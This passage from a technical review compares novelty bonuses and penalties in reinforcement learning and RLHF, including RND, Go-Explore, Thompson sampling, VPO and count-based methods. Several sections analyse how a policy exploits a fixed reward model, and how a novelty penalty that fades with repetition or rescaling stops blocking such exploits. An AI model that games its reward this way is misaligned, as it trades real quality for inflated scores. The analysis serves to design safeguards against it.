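Ordinary randomness also affects scores computed word by word. If a character's surname is equally likely to be any of 1,000 names, its surprise is log 1,000, or about 6.9, no matter how much text the predictor has seen. The penalty would discourage stories with named characters for a reason unrelated to the stories' quality.

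Rare languages are a different case because the penalty may be justified. If annotators never judged answers in Welsh, the reward model may be unreliable in Welsh, and a high novelty score is a correct warning. Adding judged Welsh answers to the training data of both the reward model and the predictor should remove the penalty. Creative writing combines the two problems. A good poem should be unlike earlier ones, so the penalty may stay high and fall most heavily on the best work.

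Summing a penalty over tokens favours short answers. At 0.01 per token, a 400-token answer incurs a total penalty of 4 and a 50-token answer incurs 0.5. Burda and colleagues similarly note that an agent whose rewards are all negative will try to end the episode as soon as it can. Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short answers but favours padding and repetition. If a 50-token answer has an average penalty of 0.02, adding 50 completely predictable tokens halves the average to 0.01. A single score for the whole response doesn't automatically have either effect, though it may still favour common templates.

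Yu and colleagues' results fit the prediction about templates, but only for problems that required a fixed format.

### When the raters disagree

Disagreement among human raters is also noise, but in the labels rather than the text. For example, readers may disagree about a joke even when it is written in ordinary language. Penalties that depend only on the input, such as RND's, do not reflect this disagreement.

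A count-based penalty can be too small when ratings are noisy. Suppose 100 people rate each of two responses as good or bad. Half rate the first response good, and 98% rate the second good. The standard error of the average is 0.05 for the first and 0.014 for the second, but the penalty is the same for both. A penalty based on the predicted spread of ratings can instead be too large, because it stays high on the first response even after a million ratings have determined the average almost exactly.

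The choice between the two depends on the designer's aim. If the aim is to find the average opinion, the penalty should shrink as ratings accumulate. If it is to avoid responses that many people dislike, a lasting penalty on disagreement may be right, but that penalty reflects a preference about risk rather than a lack of knowledge.

The table lists the predictions and how they could be tested. The experiments on caution, AdvPO and InfoRM did not fully test any of these predictions, though other researchers may have examined some.

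| Prediction | Status | Measurement that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant names and numbers raise the penalty | Apparently untested | Swap them without changing quality, then compare the change in penalty with the change in the reward model's error, before and after adding reference data |
| Rare languages keep a penalty until judged examples arrive | Apparently untested | Translate the same answers and track the penalty and the reward error as examples in that language are added |
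| Good creative writing keeps a high penalty | Apparently untested | Collect human ratings of stories and poems, and see whether the best ones lose rank even with much more reference text |
| Stronger penalties favour short, templated or repetitive answers | Partly tested, on problems with a required format | Measure length, repeated phrases and variety as the penalty weight rises, using open-ended prompts and human ratings |
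| Degenerate text can look familiar | Partly tested: exploits looked unusual in InfoRM's features but not in a standard reward model's | Mix empty, repetitive and copied text with ordinary responses and compare their scores |
| Rater disagreement doesn't change an input-based penalty | Partly tested: proved for RND with infinitely wide networks | Collect many ratings per response and compare divisive and agreed responses with equal counts |

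### Subtracting the estimated noise

Researchers have proposed several remedies for noise in exploration, where the agent receives its bonus after acting and observing the outcome. A penalty must be available before anyone acts on the choice, so it can't use the outcome. RND meets this requirement because its target can be computed from the input alone.

In *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict both the next observation and the variance around that prediction. Their bonus is the squared error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. They tested it on pairs of handwritten digits in which a 0 was always followed by the same 0, while a 1 was followed by a random digit from 2 to 9. The plain squared error stayed much higher for the random pairs, but the corrected bonus became about equal for both. In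 small grid mazes with a television the agent could trigger, the corrected bonus led to substantial exploration, but the plain squared error did not.

The correction still makes sense when novelty is penalised. In the earlier example, it would reduce the error from 0.2525 to 0.0025, removing the lasting penalty on harmless noise. But it can also cause the penalty to miss novelty. If an unfamiliar input has an error of 1.0 and the network wrongly predicts a noise variance of 0.9, the corrected error is only 0.1. The network is most likely to misjudge the noise on unfamiliar inputs, where the penalty matters most.

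An outcome that happens to fall close to the prediction can also make the difference negative, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. Setting negative values to zero prevents this but leaves some penalty for noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the estimates of its mean and variance are exact, the clipped score averages 48% of the variance. Averaging over many outcomes or features before clipping reduces this penalty.

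### Learning progress

In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward the agent for a predictor's improvement instead of its error. The bonus is the expected log error before the latest update minus the log error after it. If the error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the bonus is about 0.69. If the error on a random screen stays at 0.25, the bonus is zero.

On the digit test, this bonus reached zero for both random and fixed pairs after about 150 steps. The noise-subtracting bonus took about 400 steps and was higher for one kind of pair until then. Hou and colleagues also tested the methods on a simulated car that could trigger random readings with an extra action. With the car's possible states divided into 100 groups, the table shows the percentage of groups each method visited, averaged over five runs.

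| Bonus | No noise | Triggered noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 | 12.4% |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | 91.2 | 61.0 | 33.1% |
| RND | 45.5 | 28.0 | 38.5% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0 | 13.2 | 60.0% |
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 | 12.8 | 85.9% |

Learning progress lost the least, although its lead over the ensemble under noise was small compared with the variation between runs. Subtracting the estimated noise did poorly even without noise, so its weak result may partly reflect a poor fit to this task.

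Learning progress fails as a penalty because it needs a predictor that is still learning. After training stops, familiar inputs, random inputs and inputs unlike any of the data all score zero. Even during training, the predictor may not improve on an input far from the data, because it has no similar examples to learn from. An unfamiliar exploit would then go unpenalised.

Ensemble disagreement, which came second under noise, remains more useful when the sign is reversed. It can be computed without observing the outcome. Given enough data, the ensemble members should also agree on the average outcome of a random event, so the penalty fades there, but it can remain high where there are no data.

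### Features that leave out the noise

Inverse-dynamics features fail on triggered noise and can also be hard to learn. Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, trained them on random play in Montezuma's Revenge, and the network predicted the right action only about 15% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. Their method instead learns similar features for frames that are close together in time, so brief random details tend to cancel out.

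Keeping only what the agent controls is also the wrong criterion for a reward model. A language model chooses every word of its response but not the prompt, so this criterion would keep all the noise in the response and drop the prompt. The reward model needs the prompt because the same response can be excellent for one prompt and useless for another.

Filtering can still help if the features keep what affects the *reward*. Yu and colleagues' reward-model target and InfoRM's compressed features both do this, and worked better than less selective features. But if the features leave out something that matters to people, such as whether an unfamiliar claim is true, neither the reward nor the penalty will reflect it.

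### Explaining the outcome in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues remove noise by checking whether an outcome can be explained after the fact. Someone who bets on a six and loses can infer that the die showed another number. That explains the loss, and further bets would teach them nothing about the rules.

Their method trains one network to extract this missing information from the situation, the action and the outcome, and another to reconstruct the outcome using that information. To stop the first network from copying the outcome, training also requires the extracted information to be independent of the situation and the action. The bonus combines the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the information still depends on them. In theory, the bonus falls to zero even for random events once the networks have learned how those events work.

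In the maze tests, adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore let the agent explore about as well with noise as without. Hindsight also helped on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the previous action. With only the bonus as a reward, the original method made almost no progress there, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms.

With the sign reversed, the method could assess recorded transitions, for example to find those a learned model doesn't yet explain. It can't directly assess an action that nobody has taken, because there is no outcome to reconstruct. A learned model could generate an outcome, but it might contain the same error as the prediction it is meant to check. For a reward model, the missing outcome would be a human judgement of the new response, which the reward model is meant to replace.

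## How the score changes during training, and when new labels arrive

A novelty bonus usually falls each time the agent visits a state. This makes sense in exploration, because each visit also brings a reward from the environment and leaves less to learn. But repeating a response does not change a fixed reward model. If a novelty penalty falls with each repetition, it can disappear while the reward model's error on that response stays the same.

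### Why bonuses fade

As the bonus shrinks, the real reward comes to dominate, but the agent is also learning from a reward that keeps changing. If the bonus is 1/√n on the nth visit to a state, it averages about 0.19 over the first 100 visits but is only 0.1 on the hundredth. An agent that estimates the bonus by averaging past ones will therefore have an estimate almost twice the current bonus.

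The bonus can also run out before the agent has finished exploring. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, call this detachment and illustrate it with two mazes, one on each side of the starting point. An agent explores half of the west maze, then wanders into the east maze and explores all of it. The unexplored half of the west maze still offers a large bonus, but the agent has already used up the bonus along the path there. Its network may also have forgotten the route. Slowly restoring the bonus would not solve the problem, because the same sequence could repeat.

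The survey *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes detachment mainly as forgetting. An agent has difficulty keeping an accurate value estimate for a distant area it no longer visits.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of visited states, returns to a promising one and explores from there. Without game-specific knowledge, it averaged 43,763 points on Montezuma's Revenge, while the best earlier agents with bonuses averaged around 11,500. Go-Explore could restore saved states of the game during training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from preventing detachment.

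A later robot-arm experiment in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) doesn't settle this either. An agent with a count-based bonus found no reward in a billion frames, 50 times as many as Go-Explore used. The researchers attribute this failure mainly to derailment, in which random exploratory actions prevent the agent from returning to a promising state.

### What a penalty should count

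Suppose a familiar answer has a reward of 1 and almost no penalty. The reward model gives two unfamiliar answers a reward of 2 each, but one is really worth 2 and the other is an exploit worth 0. Each unfamiliar answer has a penalty of 2/√n, where n starts at 1.

The table shows the result after the policy has produced each unfamiliar answer 10,000 times. In the last row, annotators have also judged each of these answers enough times to bring n to 100, and the reward model has learned their true rewards from those labels.

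| What raises n | Penalty | Good answer after penalty | Exploit after penalty | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (frozen score) | 2 | 0 | 0 | Familiar answer |
| The policy's outputs | 0.02 | 1.98 | 1.98 | Either unfamiliar answer |
| Labels | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.2 | Good answer |

A frozen novelty score suits a frozen reward model, because the model's errors don't change either. Yu and colleagues used a frozen predictor this way for best-of-N. However, a good answer that the novelty penalty rules out stays ruled out no matter how long training lasts.

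If the novelty score is continually updated on the policy's own outputs, 1/√n falls from 1 to 0.01 over 10,000 samples of the exploit, even though those samples provide no information about its true reward. In the example, the exploit's penalized reward passes the familiar answer's at the fifth sample. If 1% of outputs are exploits and each update uses 1,000 responses, this happens during the first update.

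Training against the penalty also makes the exploit rarer, so the result depends on whether the policy abandons the exploit before the penalty fades. But the count never goes down, so even occasional exploits will eventually remove the penalty.

A predictor network that trains only on recent outputs may also forget the reference data, which would raise its error on those data. The penalty would then be lower for the policy's recent outputs than for answers that annotators approved. Mixing the reference data into training should reduce the forgetting, but the predictor's error on the exploit would still fall. The penalty in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, which compares each response with the policy's recent output, may have a similar weakness.

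A label on an exploit lowers its learned reward, and a label on a good answer confirms that its reward is high. Either gives a good reason to lower the penalty, so the penalty should depend on the number of labels rather than visits. A label should count only after the reward model has trained on it. More training passes over the same label should not raise the count, though they can lower the error of an ordinary RND predictor.

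Labels justify a smaller penalty only if the reward model can learn from them. If the model is too small to distinguish the exploit from a good answer, its error will remain after any number of labels, and a penalty that shrinks as 1/√n will eventually be too weak.

Of the penalties described earlier, AdvPO's comes closest to this rule because it builds its matrix from the reward model's preference data. Caution and InfoRM use reference responses from a language model that don't need labels. Adding more of these responses could make an answer look familiar even though nobody had judged it.

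### Rescaling the score

A penalty based on a frozen score can also weaken if the scale used to normalize it keeps changing. If a designer divides the penalty by its running spread on the policy's current outputs, as Burda and colleagues did with their bonus, the penalty may not rise when the outputs as a whole become less familiar. If every score triples, the spread triples too, and the rescaled penalties stay the same.

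A smaller group of exploits can have a similar effect. Suppose ordinary answers score 0.1 on average and exploits score 1.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each group. If almost all outputs are ordinary, dividing by the standard deviation turns the gap of 1 between the two averages into a gap of 20. When exploits make up 10% of outputs, the overall standard deviation is about 0.30 and the gap shrinks to 3.3, and when they make up 50%, it shrinks to 2.

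Suppose the penalty weight is 0.2 and an exploit's learned reward is 1 higher than an ordinary answer's. At first the penalty is four times this advantage. Once exploits exceed about 4% of outputs, the penalty is smaller than the advantage. It becomes larger again only when exploits exceed about 96%, because the outputs then vary little.

A penalty that works from the start may keep exploits below 4%, but their share could rise above that in a batch of prompts where exploits are unusually common. Computing the scale once on labelled responses avoids this, and the scale then needs to change only when the reward model is retrained.

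### A bonus for labelling and a penalty for deployment

If developers can collect new labels, they can use both a novelty bonus and a novelty penalty in the same training loop. They use the bonus to choose which responses people will judge. They then update the reward model and the counts with the new labels, and use the penalty to limit what the policy learns or what users receive until the next round.

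In the earlier two-option example, the bonus selects the barely tried option B for more trials, while the penalty keeps users on the well-tested option A. If B's true value is 0.80, five new trials with that average are enough to raise its penalized score above A's. If B's true value is 0.50, the bonus stops selecting it after about 15 new trials, before any user has received it.

The candidates for labelling should not come only from the heavily penalized policy. That policy would rarely produce anything unfamiliar, so the bonus would have little effect on which candidates are selected.

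Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement between reward models as a bonus. They trained simulated robot arms on preferences from a program that knew the true rewards and compared pairs of short clips of behaviour. Their method, RUNE, trains three reward models and adds the standard deviation of their predictions to the average.

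This bonus depends more on labels than on visits. Even if a robot has passed through a state a thousand times, the models' predictions of its reward can still differ if the comparisons give little information about it. Liang and colleagues report larger gains from RUNE than from three bonuses based on unfamiliar states or errors in predicting the next state. On a task of sweeping an object into a hole, RUNE raised the success rate from 80% to 100% with 10,000 comparisons. On a door-unlocking task with 2,500 comparisons, the rate rose from 64% to 80%, but the standard deviation across five runs was at least 40 points both with and without RUNE.

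RUNE also multiplies the bonus by a weight that decays with training time, regardless of how many labels arrive. This ends exploration on schedule, but the same decay would be dangerous for a penalty, because the penalty would weaken even if annotators had stopped adding labels. If the weight fell by 0.01% per step, it would halve about every 6,900 steps.

### Choosing responses by Thompson sampling

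Thompson sampling is an alternative to adding a bonus when using uncertainty to choose what to label. It draws one plausible reward function at random and chooses the best option under it. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes that drawing from the exact distribution of plausible rewards is intractable for nearly all reward models of this size. A common approximation is an ensemble in which each member serves as one plausible reward function.

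*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) tested a version called double Thompson sampling. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a small language model from Google, generated 100 responses. The method picked a random member of a ten-network ensemble and selected the response that member scored highest. It then drew members until one scored a different response highest, and sent the two responses for comparison. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro simulated the human choice.

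Infomax, which selects the pair whose preference probability is most uncertain, did very well early on but later fell far behind Thompson sampling. Infomax can use labels to refine the reward estimate of a response already known to be poor. Thompson sampling ignores a response that no ensemble member ranks first, however much the members disagree about it.

Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many labels to match the performance that random sampling reached with 30,000. But the experiment used only half of the loop described above. To measure performance between labelling rounds, Dwaracherla and colleagues chose the response with the highest reward out of 100 without subtracting uncertainty, though they could have used the same ensemble to compute a penalty.

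In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a later project from the same group, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) also updated the language model as labels arrived. They used a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and preferences simulated by a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched standard offline RLHF trained on 200,000. They also project a thousandfold gain in label efficiency at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond the experiment.

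Uncertainty accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The method also updates both models after every 64 prompts and adds a small positive constant to each training signal. Performance eventually collapsed unless the method used that constant or a lower learning rate.

The experiment explores only while collecting labels, when the model samples each token from the five most likely ones. In the final test, it always picks the most likely token. The KL penalty also changes during training, because its reference is a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how far it can eventually move from its starting point, which is easier to justify when new labels keep correcting the reward model than when the reward model is fixed.

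*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* uses a bonus proportional to 1/√(N + λ), where N estimates how often a prompt and response have appeared in the collected preference data and λ is a small constant. Repeating a response without sending it for judgement does not raise N, so it does not reduce the bonus. For linear rewards, the paper proves that the total loss of a version of this approach grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss falls towards zero.

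### One objective with a switchable sign

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, build optimism and pessimism into the fitting of the reward function, without computing a novelty score. Their method, VPO, minimizes

ℓ(r) − sign × α × J*(r).

Here ℓ(r) measures how badly a reward function r fits the comparisons, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. J*(r) is the highest value any policy could reach if r were correct, after subtracting the usual KL penalty.

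Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, the online form (sign +1) favours those under which the best policy would do very well, and the offline form (sign −1) favours those under which it would do less well.

Comparisons depend only on differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the fit unchanged but raises J* by 10. Cen and colleagues prevent this by requiring rewards to average zero under a fixed calibration policy. If that policy is the reference model, J*(r) becomes β times the KL divergence from the reference model to the new policy, with the average taken over the reference model's responses. The online form then favors new policies that are further from the reference model, while the offline form favors closer ones.

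A policy can move away from the reference model by favouring familiar responses even more, as well as by favouring unfamiliar ones. Suppose the reference model gives a familiar response a probability of 0.9 and an unfamiliar one 0.1. A policy that gives each a probability of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.37, and so does a policy that raises the familiar response to 0.999. The online term rewards both changes about equally, so the labels have to determine which way the policy moves.

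Cen and colleagues prove guarantees for both forms when rewards are linear in known features. The online form's total loss grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The offline form's loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided the data cover the best policy well. The online bound contains the factor exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward weights and β is the strength of the KL penalty. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000, so the bound is of little use for practical training with a weak KL penalty.

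In small bandit simulations, the online form lost slightly more during the first 100 rounds than a learner without the extra term, but it lost less in the long run. The offline form did better than ordinary fitting at every dataset size.

Cen and colleagues tested both forms on language models, using the online form for summarization and the offline form for multiple-choice science questions. They report that both did well against other methods and that the offline form avoided overoptimization. The science questions are a limited test of caution, because the training data compared the correct answer with every wrong one. An open-ended task would leave many more possible responses unjudged.

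### When an intended bonus has the wrong effect

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that bonuses based on J* often fail to encourage exploration. They say in the abstract that these bonuses push the policy towards responses the reference model already favours, including under the usual KL penalty. But in their proof, the bonus has no effect under that penalty.

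The reason is that, if nothing fixes the average reward, training can raise J* by adding the same amount to the reward of every response, without changing the fit to the comparisons or the policy. Cen and colleagues' calibration condition prevents this shift, so the proof does not apply to VPO when that condition is imposed. Li and colleagues also accept that earlier bonuses often work in practice because their designers adapted them.

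The conservative push appears with other measures of distance. The usual KL divergence averages over the new policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. If developers use forward KL in both the bonus and the policy's training, the bonus becomes

E[log(π/π_ref)],

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new policy and the reference model give a response, and E averages over the reference model's responses. This is highest when the two models are identical. In the example with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, moving to 0.5 and 0.5 lowers it by 0.37. Apart from its weight, the term is the same as the one VPO uses for pessimism when the reference model is the calibration policy. A term intended as a bonus therefore acts as a penalty.

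Li and colleagues require a bonus to favour raising a response's probability more strongly the less often that response has been sampled. In practice, they judge rarity by the probability the reference model gives the response. They also add a term to the reward inside the bonus to cancel the pull towards the reference model.

With the usual KL penalty, one of the resulting bonuses is −E[π], again averaged over the reference model's responses. It pushes down each response's probability in proportion to how often the reference model produces it. The push on a response with reference probability 0.5 is 500 times as strong as the push on one with reference probability 0.001. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this leaves more probability for responses the reference model rarely produces.

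They tested three such bonuses with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Training ran for three rounds, and a fixed reward model supplied the preferences. The table gives win rates against the starting model, with a range for the three repaired bonuses. Hellinger distance also measures how far apart two distributions are.

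| Language model | Distance measure | No bonus | Unrepaired bonus | Repaired bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Usual KL | 78.4 | 78.4 | 79.7–81.0 |
| Mistral | Hellinger | 72.7 | 71.5 | 74.0–75.7 |
| Mistral | Forward KL | 51.1 | 47.5 | 51.7–52.8 |
| Llama 3 | Usual KL | 73.1 | 73.1 | 74.3–75.0 |
| Llama 3 | Hellinger | 71.1 | 68.2 | 71.7–73.3 |
| Llama 3 | Forward KL | 67.4 | 68.0 | 67.7–68.9 |

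With the usual KL penalty, the unrepaired bonus made no difference, as the proof predicts. With the other measures, it lowered the win rate in three of four cases. The repaired bonuses did better than no bonus in every row of the results table, but most gains were only one to three points, and the table doesn't show how much results varied between runs.

The policies trained with a repaired bonus produced more responses that were unlikely under the reference model, but their wording was hardly more varied. The share of distinct four-word sequences was 84.2% without a bonus and at most 84.5% with one.

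Li and colleagues calculated the bonus only on responses that had lost a comparison, to avoid making preferred responses less likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from lowering the probability of rejected responses more strongly, rather than from exploration. Lowering it by the same extra amount regardless of novelty would help separate the two effects.

The repaired bonus also doesn't count labels, so a response that the reference model rarely produces remains novel by this measure even after annotators have judged many like it. Li and colleagues suggest that earlier versions of the policy could replace the reference model, but the bonus would then measure how often those policies had produced a response, not how often people had judged it.

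### Reasoning models and exploitable rewards

The difference between visits and labels matters less if a program can check every answer. When a language model attempts a mathematics problem, for example, the program can immediately label the final answer correct or incorrect. Each visit then comes with a label, so a bonus that shrinks as visits increase has the same justification as in a video game.

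*Count Counts* (2025) uses a count-based bonus for this kind of training. It estimates the counts with a coin-flipping network like the one Lobel and colleagues developed. Its stated aim is to overcome fixed and rare rewards.

Li and colleagues tested their bonuses on problems where exploration should matter most. They took about 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, could solve within two attempts, which left about 12,000. A program checked the answers. After training, they measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct.

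| Test | DPO | DPO with repaired bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.8 | 92.8–93.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 57.8 | 64.6–65.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 23.2 | 28.2–29.5 |

These gains are larger than most of those in the preference experiment, as expected if the bonus helps find correct answers that the starting model rarely produces. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gain there is fewer than two problems. Checking the final answer also leaves part of the reasoning unlabelled, since a faulty argument can end in the right number.

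A novelty bonus may do lasting harm when the reward model is fixed and the policy can exploit it. Suppose each sample has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing a particular exploit. The chance of finding it within 10,000 samples is about 10%, but a bonus that makes the exploit 20 times as likely in each sample raises this to about 86%. The bonus fades as the policy repeats the exploit, but the inflated reward remains, so training continues to reinforce the exploit. If people labeled the exploit, finding it early would be useful because the reward model could learn to score it correctly.

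The experiments with simulated preferences can't fully measure this risk. Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues used a reward model both to supply the preferences and to judge the results, so an answer that exploited that model would have counted as a success. Li and colleagues used an outside judge, GPT-4, for one comparison. With Llama 3 and the usual KL penalty, the score was 25.7 without a bonus, and 24.9, 26.1 and 28.3 with the three repaired bonuses. These scores show no sign of widespread exploitation, but the gain over no bonus is less consistent than in the comparisons against the starting model.
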